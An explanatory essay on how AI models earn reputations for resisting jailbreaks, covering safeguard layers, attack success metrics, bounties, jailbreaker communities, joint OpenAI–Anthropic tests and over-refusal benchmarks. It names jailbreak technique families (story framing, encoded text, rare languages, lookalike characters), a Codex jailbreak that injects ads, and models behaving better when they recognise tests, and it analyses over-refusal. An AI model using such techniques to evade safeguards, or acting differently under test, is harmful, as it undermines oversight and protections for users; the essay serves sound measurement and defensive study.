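# How AI models earn reputations for being hard to jailbreak, and whether those reputations hold

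## What does it mean for a model to be hard to jailbreak?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can provide a good deal of information about chemistry, biology and computer security, some of which would help someone who wanted to do harm. Developers try to block that help with safeguards, which are any measures they put between a user and harmful output, including training the model to decline, separate programs that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account controls. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to block.

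Some models have a reputation for resisting jailbreaks, but outsiders have trouble telling which of them deserve it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of attacking models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) pointed out that breaking a model looks very easy on Twitter and hard in some companies' papers. Part of this conflict is about facts, but probably a larger part comes from people meaning different things by "hard to jailbreak".

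*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, gives a testable definition of a successful jailbreak. An attacker starts with a harmful request, P, that the model, M, would normally refuse, and turns it into a different prompt, T(P), for instance by wrapping it in a story. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, decides that the model's answer, M(T(P)), fulfills P. The judge compares the answer with P rather than T(P) because the new wording may make the original intent unrecognizable.

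This excludes two kinds of answers that people often confuse with jailbreaks. A wrong answer to a harmless question is an error, and a harmful answer to a plain harmful request is a safety failure that took no trick to produce. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Each model received 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in disguise. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 percent of the plain requests and 18.65 percent of the disguised ones, so the disguises added about 7.6 percentage points. Quoting 18.65 percent as the effect of jailbreaking would make that effect look more than twice as large as it was.

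Rude and embarrassing answers are also a separate issue. Davies distinguishes a single toxic answer from a jailbreak that works as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. Leaking the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, doesn't count as a jailbreak either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, excludes such leaks from its jailbreak reports and publishes its system prompts itself.

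### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Some safeguards are in place before a user types anything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's tests of the model at release, vetted biologists and security researchers can apply for a more permissive configuration than the public gets. The system prompt can also include safety instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes such instructions.

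A safety classifier may then screen the request. This is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. If the request passes, it goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse certain requests. If the model starts to answer anyway, further checks can interrupt it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether the answer should continue. Another monitor sorts messages by topic and sends those about biology, chemistry or hacking to a slower model, which compares them with OpenAI's policy and blocks the worst.

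In the last layer, OpenAI looks for patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban the user even if each request looked tolerable on its own.

A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which layer of the system produced it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives a rare count of refusals by layer. An input filter called Jev blocked 24 harmless test prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only three more. A user who saw those 27 refusals would probably have called the model overcautious, even though the filter produced 24 of them.

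Claims of robustness can confuse the trained model with the deployed product, which includes the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards because the general public can use it. A statement about how hard "the model" is to jailbreak can't be true of both products unless the safeguards make no difference.

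Blocking safeguards can make a very large difference. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, meaning single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent without a jailbreak, so the technique reduced its skill by almost nothing. With the blocking on, the same jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent, and after further repairs that attack solved none.

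Developers often publish jailbreak results only for the model itself, without the safeguards around it. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare the models' refusal training. They don't measure how often an attacker would succeed against either model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its jailbreak tests cover one layer, without the production safeguards.

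### Four things a claim has to fix

Even for a single product, "hard to jailbreak" is too vague to check unless the speaker specifies the type of harm, the attacker, the form of access, and what counts as success.

A model can be hard to jailbreak in one domain and easy in another. Davies describes one model that took the institute's attackers about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The company had put its effort into biology. A system card can therefore be right that such a model is robust in that domain, even if other people easily get toxic output from it.

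The attacker's skill and budget matter about as much. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit of 67 jailbreak components drawn largely from public sources. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining them, a random search of 1,000 combinations and an expert-guided search of 500. On the only two models that either method jailbroke, the experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks in half as many tries. FAR.AI also estimates how much money an attacker with the toolkit would spend on random search before finding one universal jailbreak. Where the search found none, the estimate is only a lower bound, and it holds only for this kind of attacker. The toolkit leaves out adaptive attacks, which are adjusted based on how a particular target responds.

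How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on what the attacker knows about its defenses. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Real attackers have none of that. A jailbreak that takes such a team an afternoon might take an equally skilled outsider far longer, but the test result doesn't show how much longer.

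How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the attacker's access. Someone using a chat website faces the developer's system prompt and every layer of defense behind it. Someone using a programming interface, through which software sends requests directly, can often write the system prompt and supply the earlier turns of the conversation. Most of the layers are gone for someone who downloads the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model. No one screens the traffic or can ban the account, and the attacker can alter the model until its refusal training stops working. A claim that an open-weight model is robust can therefore apply only to the model as released.

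The remaining question is what counts as a successful jailbreak, and this is where developers and their critics most often talk past each other. One bad answer is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Developers mostly worry about universal jailbreaks, and not only because that standard is convenient for them. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will spend far more effort and get worse results. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unblock things that were probably harmless, narrow ones, which unblock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones. It has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks.

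The argument is reasonable, but it sets a standard that is much easier for a developer to meet. A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have any number of narrow ones, and Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to those. Definitions of "universal" also vary. Timm and colleagues require a technique to succeed on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain. OpenAI's outside testers required forbidden answers on "multiple examples" before putting a technique through longer tests.

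An invented claim that specifies all four things might read: "A $10,000 random search through an ordinary API account found no technique that worked on at least three quarters of a list of biological requests." This is much less impressive than "hard to jailbreak", but another laboratory could try to disprove it.

### Two ways to count a success

Most tests boil their results down to an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attack attempts that succeed, and sometimes it means that. At other times it means the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and makes ten attempts at each (the numbers are invented):

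| Harmful requests | Attempts | Successful attempts | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on which every attempt fails | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 on which one attempt in ten succeeds | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 on which half the attempts succeed | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| All 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 40 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **8%** | **40%** |

The same 1,000 attempts can correctly give a success rate of 8 percent or 40 percent, depending on how successes are counted. The first figure is closer to what a casual attacker with one try would experience. The second better describes an attacker who keeps trying until something works, and it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so even when p is very small, success becomes almost certain as K grows.

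In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 89 percent for their own jailbreaking method and 31 percent for a rival. Their figure was based on the best of 392 answers to each harmful request, and the rival's on a single answer. A request with a 1 percent chance of getting harmful help on each attempt has about a 98 percent chance of getting it at least once in 392 attempts. The two figures can't show which method is better, because they measure different things.

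In its adaptive tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the stricter standard for the defender. The model passes only if it withstands every attack in a budget of n, so the score means little unless n is reported.

Neither rate shows whether a universal jailbreak exists. A rate of 90 percent per request could come from one technique that works on 90 percent of requests, or from ten techniques that each work on a different 9 percent. Both rates also depend on what the judge counts as harmful help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unchanged had a success rate of 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when a stricter scorer evaluated the answers.

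### The opposite error

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking harmless requests, such as a programmer's request for help fixing an ordinary bug. Each harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive.

Developers care about both errors because a missed attack may help someone do serious damage, while false positives affect paying users and cybersecurity professionals. They also can't judge a safeguard only by the attacks it misses because, as Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably benign, as a safety margin, and accepted that this would frustrate users. Whether refusing more requests in general also makes a model harder to jailbreak is a separate question.

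On a public chatbot, even a low false positive rate means refusing many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier classifier system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, or roughly one request in 260, and raised computing costs by 23 percent. The refusals and added cost were enough to limit its use in a real product.

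## How does a model get a reputation for robustness?

Most people with an opinion about which AI models are hard to jailbreak have probably never tried to jailbreak one. They rely on what developers, academics, journalists and hobbyists publish, and these sources often disagree. When Davies contrasted Twitter with company papers, he also mentioned academic research and said "who knows" what it shows.

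Disagreement about a model's robustness can start within a day of its release. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI reported that they resisted established jailbreak tests about as well as its o4-mini model, and it offered $500,000 in a challenge for outsiders to find new risks. On August 6 an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted that the models were "liberated" and listed methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. A reader could have concluded that the models were robust, that nobody knew yet, or that they were already broken. The three messages are compatible, because OpenAI had measured resistance to known attacks and was asking outsiders to find unknown ones, while Pliny needed only a few successes.

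### Developers and academics

Developers can gather more evidence about a model's robustness than anyone else. They can test the model before release, with its safeguards on or off, and look for attacks in real traffic afterwards. But they can't test attacks that nobody has invented yet, and their test prompts may not resemble real use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), posted on OpenAI's alignment blog, warns that the usual test prompts can be "narrow, unrepresentative, or recognizable as tests." A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with a customer.

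A strong result helps a developer sell the model and defend the decision to release it. A weak result can still help, because a low score for last year's model makes this year's look better, and admitting a weakness can make the rest of a system card more believable. The developer chooses which tests to publish, so a system card with no bad results is weak evidence that there were none.

Academics can run the same test on several companies' models, which developers do less often. But they usually work from outside and can't see which safeguards a company has switched on or changed. They also benefit from striking numbers, such as a nearly perfect success rate for a new attack or a nearly zero success rate against a new defense. The mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized favored the new method, though this may not have been deliberate.

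Academic test results also go out of date quickly. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Five of them got forbidden answers in more than 95 percent of attempts on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, and about 71 percent of the prompts the researchers tried on it succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. But the new version still wasn't robust. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7 to 85.7 percent, so the update had probably trained the system to catch particular wordings.

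### Competitions, bounties and leaderboards

Competitions and bounties pay outsiders to break models, so they attract people who adapt their attacks to the target. They can also have the same attackers test many models. Davies used data from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, a security startup, to check whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak. They were slightly harder, but scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a model's capability is weak evidence of its robustness.

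Bounty organizers only see the attacks that people submit. Someone with a working jailbreak can also use it or sell it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone in that business would lose money by telling Anthropic how the jailbreak works. A bounty that receives few valid reports may therefore mean that the model is strong, that the prize is too small, or that the best attackers would rather use or sell their jailbreaks. The developer funding the bounty gains either a weakness to fix or an unclaimed prize to advertise.

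The public may also learn about a bounty's findings late. 0DIN (2026), which runs a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities, lists one jailbreak as disclosed on December 18, 2025 and published on July 10, 2026. It lists another, which affected many models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, as disclosed on July 15, 2025 and published almost nine months later, on April 6, 2026. The delay gives developers time to respond, but in the meantime a model can keep a reputation for robustness that its developer may already know is undeserved.

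0DIN also turns its submissions into a leaderboard. *0DIN’s Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the method. Hunters send in prompts, and 0DIN runs each one against every model in the program and pays if any model scores 70 percent or more on 0DIN's test. Confirmed jailbreaks go into an automated scanner, which held over 450 in July 2025. The leaderboard counts how many of them work on each model, and fewer is better.

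This measures how well existing techniques carry over to a model, not how long a skilled person would need to find a new one. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the leaderboard, which promotes the scanner. The scanner looks more useful the more jailbreaks it contains.

### Who posts jailbreaks, and why

Two studies from the first year of ChatGPT describe the people who post jailbreaks. In one, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. About 79 percent of the accounts shared a jailbreak only once, which the researchers took as a sign that most were amateurs. Only 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active one posted 36 in 250 days. The paper's 131 "jailbreak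 communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people.

These users rated one another's work informally. Visitors to the site JailbreakChat voted on which prompts were effective, and people elsewhere argued in the comments about whether a prompt worked. A vote can show that a prompt is popular, but it usually doesn't show which harmful request the voter tried, on which version of the model, or how many times.

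What people post also depends heavily on which models they attack. On FlowGPT, a site where uploaders had to name their target, 90 percent of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3 percent were for GPT-4. A rarely used model could have had no public jailbreaks and still have been easy to break. Some people also hid their jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

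Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included senior scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. One thought the active circle on Twitter was "maybe at most like a dozen people."

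Most of the attackers worked in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Some had other incentives. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw, another hoped to be hired, and a third wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his company's AI under control. Reporting that a model held up would serve none of these goals.

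Inie and colleagues found no public standards for recording results, and most of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet. A screenshot can show that a model gave a bad answer once, but it leaves out the failed attempts unless the person who took it mentions them. One interviewee complained about people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones, and announce that "the model is 12% toxic." That figure describes one prompt, and a different prompt could have given a very different number.

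The study acknowledges that it can't show much about criminals, because its interviewees attack models openly. Financial motives have also become more visible since then. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Haiou changes the agent's instructions so that its answers keep advertising an outside company's gateway to language models. Whoever benefits from the advertisements has a reason to spread the toolkit even if it is a mediocre jailbreak.

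Both studies are about attackers. There seems to be no comparable research on which models users or business customers believe are hard to jailbreak, where those beliefs come from, or whether they change after a public jailbreak. Any claim that system cards influence these beliefs more than Twitter does, or the reverse, is therefore a guess.

### Pliny's announcement of July 2026

Pliny is probably the best-known jailbreaker, and has a long record of posting jailbreaks within hours or days of a model's release. Breaking models in public has brought Pliny both attention and money. *TIME* magazine named Pliny one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen provided a grant, and companies have paid Pliny for short red-teaming contracts.

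On July 24, 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak technique that was supposed to be effective on all models, but didn't publish it. There are good reasons to withhold such a technique, since publishing it would give it to everyone, but doing so also left readers with very little to check. "All models" could mean the flagship chatbots of a few companies or every model Pliny had tried. "Effective" could mean one forbidden answer per model or a universal jailbreak. Without the technique, other people couldn't repeat the attack, count how often it failed, or find out whether it got past the safety classifiers as well as the refusal training.

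A reader could still give the announcement some weight. Pliny had broken many models before, and the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tried by December 2025, so it was already likely that every model had some weakness. For the same reason, hearing it again from Pliny shouldn't have changed many minds. The more surprising claim was that a single technique worked on every model. If true, this would have been important news, because it meant that safeguards built by competing companies shared a flaw, but it was also the claim that most needed evidence.

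The announcement also didn't help anyone rank models, because "effective on all models" doesn't show how hard each one was to break. Davies described two models, released six months apart, that his team broke. The first took about ten minutes, using a public attack the team already knew. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

Others can check an unpublished jailbreak if its inventor gives it to the developers or to a body like the UK institute, which can then report how well it works without publishing it. Until that happens, readers must rely on the track record of whoever announced it.

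### Journalists and ordinary users

Journalists mostly depend on the other sources, and their reports leave out details. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presented the bypass of that model's restrictions as settled, while Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

A reputation for caution makes a failure more newsworthy. On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in a Greek technology outlet, covered a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't answer emails from people who point out its mistakes. In July, the researcher and collaborators from SEI CERT, a US computer security center, had described several ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots. According to the headline, a jailbreak still works. The article introduces Anthropic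 as the most "responsible" AI company, in its own quotation marks, and the same complaint about a company without that image would have made a duller story. Readers can't tell from a headline like this whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal.

Almost all of ordinary users' direct experience with a model comes from harmless requests. They notice when it refuses one, but they rarely see how it responds to a skilled attack and have no particular reason to find out.

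### A ranking put to the test

Anthropic's models had a reputation for being hard to trick almost from the start. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had heard from Riley Goodside, a well-known prompt writer, that classical prompt injection "doesn't seem to work at all against the Anthropic model." This was a secondhand report about one model. Prompt injection, which means inserting text that overrides the developer's instructions, is also related to jailbreaking but not the same thing.

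In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, which gave a rare chance to check such a ranking. OpenAI (2025) used its internal safety tests to compare Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are not. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect training rather than the products that customers used.

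OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for around 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was. The headline figure is the average of 1 minus that score over the most harmful tenth of the attempts, or roughly 120 answers, so a few dozen grading mistakes could change it considerably.

o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the two Claude models on this measure. OpenAI's staff then read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. It often failed answers that steered away from the harmful part of a request instead of refusing outright, and the Claude models gave such answers more often. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and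 the grader failed it.

Some of the difference between the models was real. The Claude models were easier to jailbreak when a harmful request was disguised as a question about history, while o3's failures mostly involved encoded text, translations into less common languages, and combinations of tricks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly less robust than all four reasoning models, even after allowing for grading errors.

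In a second test, the model played a math tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, and the attacker tried to persuade it to give the answer anyway. Both o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. The best models had different weaknesses. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message from a program director, but was more likely to accept that the rules had changed partway through the conversation. The reverse was true of o3. A tester could therefore rank either model first by choosing which arguments to include.

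Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both did better than o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, although OpenAI pointed out that people had written these attacks against OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on keeping a password secret. The Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini on a harder version with a secret phrase. These results fit what Goodside had noticed more than two years earlier, but they don't show that Claude was harder to jailbreak.

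OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, which makes its corrections in Claude's favor more credible. It also warned readers against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The fairest reading is that the four reasoning models performed similarly and neither company had a general lead.

Press coverage gave a simpler picture. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as models that were more often willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI tested o4-mini against its own jailbreaks, while Anthropic tested whether models would go along with misuse in simulated scenarios.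 But someone who read only one of the articles would have come away with a very different opinion of o4-mini from someone who read only the other.

### How reputations go wrong

A new model can inherit a reputation from its predecessor or from the company that made it. This is partly justified, because companies differ. Davies said that his team might need 30 minutes to jailbreak one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. But the joint evaluation found a clearer difference between o3 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, than between o3 and the Claude models. A reputation for OpenAI's models based on o3's robustness would have been misleading about GPT-4o.

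Writers also credit new models with older models' results. Figueroa's leaderboard post explains why each of its top five models is so hard to jailbreak. For Claude Sonnet 4, it mentions a 45 percent cut in unnecessary refusals, but its source is an announcement about an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the links at the end of the post carry the tag that ChatGPT adds to links it provides, which suggests that a chatbot helped find the explanations.

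The same post shows how a good score can make a model seem unbreakable when it is repeated without details of the test. The post lists "perfect test performance" among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strengths because the model blocked all 37 jailbreak attempts in a test by another company, Holistic AI. By 0DIN's own count, 82 jailbreaks worked on that model. Both numbers can be correct, since Holistic AI used 37 attacks and 0DIN had a library of over 450.

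People can also mistake refusals for robustness. In the joint evaluation, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of questions in tests of factual knowledge without web access, mostly because of uncertainty about the answer. Sonnet 4 also declined, on privacy grounds, to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, though Opus 4 named it. A user who met many such refusals might well have concluded that Claude was hard to jailbreak, but these questions weren't attacks, and both models answered harmful questions when they were phrased as questions about history.

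Even a refusal under attack can be misleading evidence of robustness. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 sometimes withstood jailbreaks translated into languages such as Guaraní, spoken mainly in Paraguay, but OpenAI explained that they apparently hadn't understood the question. A later model that understands Guaraní better could lose that protection.

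## Is a model that refuses more also harder to break?

A model that refuses more is harder to break only up to a point. Strictness makes misuse harder for people who ask for harmful help openly or disguise their requests badly, but it does much less against a good disguise. Some models also refuse many harmless requests because they are bad at recognizing harm, and attackers can exploit the same weakness.

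People understandably infer robustness from refusals, since a chatbot that won't discuss cancer seems unlikely to help with a biological weapon. The same refusal training and safety classifiers produce both kinds of refusal, so the two are probably related.

### Strictness and accuracy

Suppose a safeguard gives every request a suspicion score and blocks those that score above a threshold t. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. The safeguard then blocks a share 1 − Φ(t) of the harmless requests and misses a share Φ(t − 3) of the harmful ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

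With the threshold halfway between the groups, at 1.5, both error rates are 6.7 percent. Lowering it to 1 makes the safeguard stricter, which cuts missed harmful requests to 2.3 percent but raises false positives to 15.9 percent.

But these harmful requests are undisguised. Suppose an attacker can disguise them so that they score around 1 instead of 3. The same change in the threshold then cuts misses only from 69 to 50 percent. If the attacker can keep trying and each attempt is independent, they need two attempts on average to get through, instead of about 1.4.

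| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 0.02% | 6.7% |

To miss only 6.7 percent of the disguised requests, the safeguard would have to block 69 percent of the harmless ones.

The developer could instead make the classifier better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Suppose that after retraining, disguised requests score around 2 and harmless ones still score around 0. With the threshold still at 1.5, misses fall from 69 to 31 percent and false positives stay at 6.7 percent. To get the same improvement from the old classifier, the developer would have to lower its threshold to 0.5, which would block 31 percent of harmless requests. Someone who judged the two systems by their refusals would probably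 think the old classifier with the lower threshold was much harder to break, although both miss the same share of disguised requests.

Whether strictness is worthwhile also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful and undisguised, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 catches 44 more of them and blocks about 92,000 more harmless requests. A developer might accept that if the 44 requests could lead to a catastrophe, but probably not if they would lead to rude jokes.

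Real safeguards have several layers, and their scores don't follow neat bell curves. The example still helps interpret test results because it separates two changes that both show up as more refusals of harmful requests.

### Llama 2 and the early Claude models

In 2023 people often complained that chatbots refused obviously harmless requests. One complaint, in a thread on the forum Hacker News, was that Claude 2.1 wouldn't kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

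Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) turned such complaints into a test, *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Where possible, they made an unsafe question by changing a few words of a safe one, so a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. They then read all the models' answers themselves.

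The largest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that had an explicitly harmless setting, such as a game or a film. The model fully refused 14 percent of the safe questions without its original system prompt, which Meta dropped after criticism that included an early version of this research.

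Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words. If so, these refusals are partly a symptom of weak safeguards. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse a request to kill a program, and it may also miss a harmful request that avoids such words. Researchers soon found ways to break Llama 2 despite its strictness.

GPT-4 did better on both halves of the test. It fully refused only 6.4 percent of the safe questions, mostly about fictional characters' private details, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions. So even in 2023, a model could refuse almost every plain harmful question while refusing far fewer harmless ones than Llama 2.

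The best evidence for a link between refusing harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test. The researchers had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them into harmless ones that other models might refuse. Three more models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The test has 80,000 of these harmless prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. The researchers also picked out a harder set of about 1,000 harmless prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused.

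Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the difficult harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 percent of the difficult harmless prompts, and the largest Llama 2 refused 96 percent. These figures overstate how often the models refused ordinary requests, because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused refusals. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the full set of 80,000 prompts, but those also came from a process designed to provoke refusals.

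Some of the correlation seems to come from developers moving the threshold for refusal. Between March 2023 and January 2024, the share of difficult harmless prompts that successive versions of GPT-3.5 refused fell from 57 percent to 13 percent, but the last version refused only 62 percent of the harmful prompts. The GPT-4 models refused harmless prompts about as rarely and harmful ones much more often, which suggests that they distinguished between the two more accurately.

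Cui and colleagues also added a system prompt asking models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 then refused around 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, but also 55 points more of the harmless ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral's large model, which refused around 20 points more of the harmful prompts and 10 points more of the harmless ones.

The correlation of 0.89 is strong evidence that models that refused plain harmful prompts more often also tended to over-refuse more. But neither OR-Bench nor XSTest measured how models responded to jailbreaks. Anyone who cites these tests as evidence that cautious models are hard to jailbreak is assuming that models respond to disguised requests the same way they respond to plain ones.

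### Tests from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, XSTest was so easy for leading models that their scores barely differed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected results for six companies' models from a Stanford benchmark. All six scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on XSTest. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, where higher scores are safer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 0.97 on XSTest, but GPT-5 had the highest HarmBench score and Grok 4 the lowest.

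When the harmless prompts are harder, the link between over-refusal and safety partly returns. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 14 out of 100 for risk and scored 21.8 for over-refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for over-refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar to DeepSeek-R1, at 66 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1, however, scored 22 for risk, only eight points above Claude, and 5.2 for over-refusal, about a quarter of Claude's score, so most of Claude's extra refusals seem to have added little safety.

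A better test of the inference would disguise the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. They disguised the requests by replacing ordinary letters with lookalike characters. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

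| Model | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Disguised harmful | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A test that sent only disguised harmful requests would rank Llama first. But Llama refused disguised harmless requests just as often, so its high score doesn't show that it detected any harm. Mistral, which refused only 38 percent of the plain harmful requests, looks about as safe as Qwen once the requests are disguised.

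Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all such text, since few legitimate users write that way. Blanket refusal stops this attack but may not stop the next one. When the researchers used a different set of unusual letters that Llama could also read, the model refused 59 percent of the harmful requests and 41 percent of the harmless ones, so an attacker would use those letters instead.

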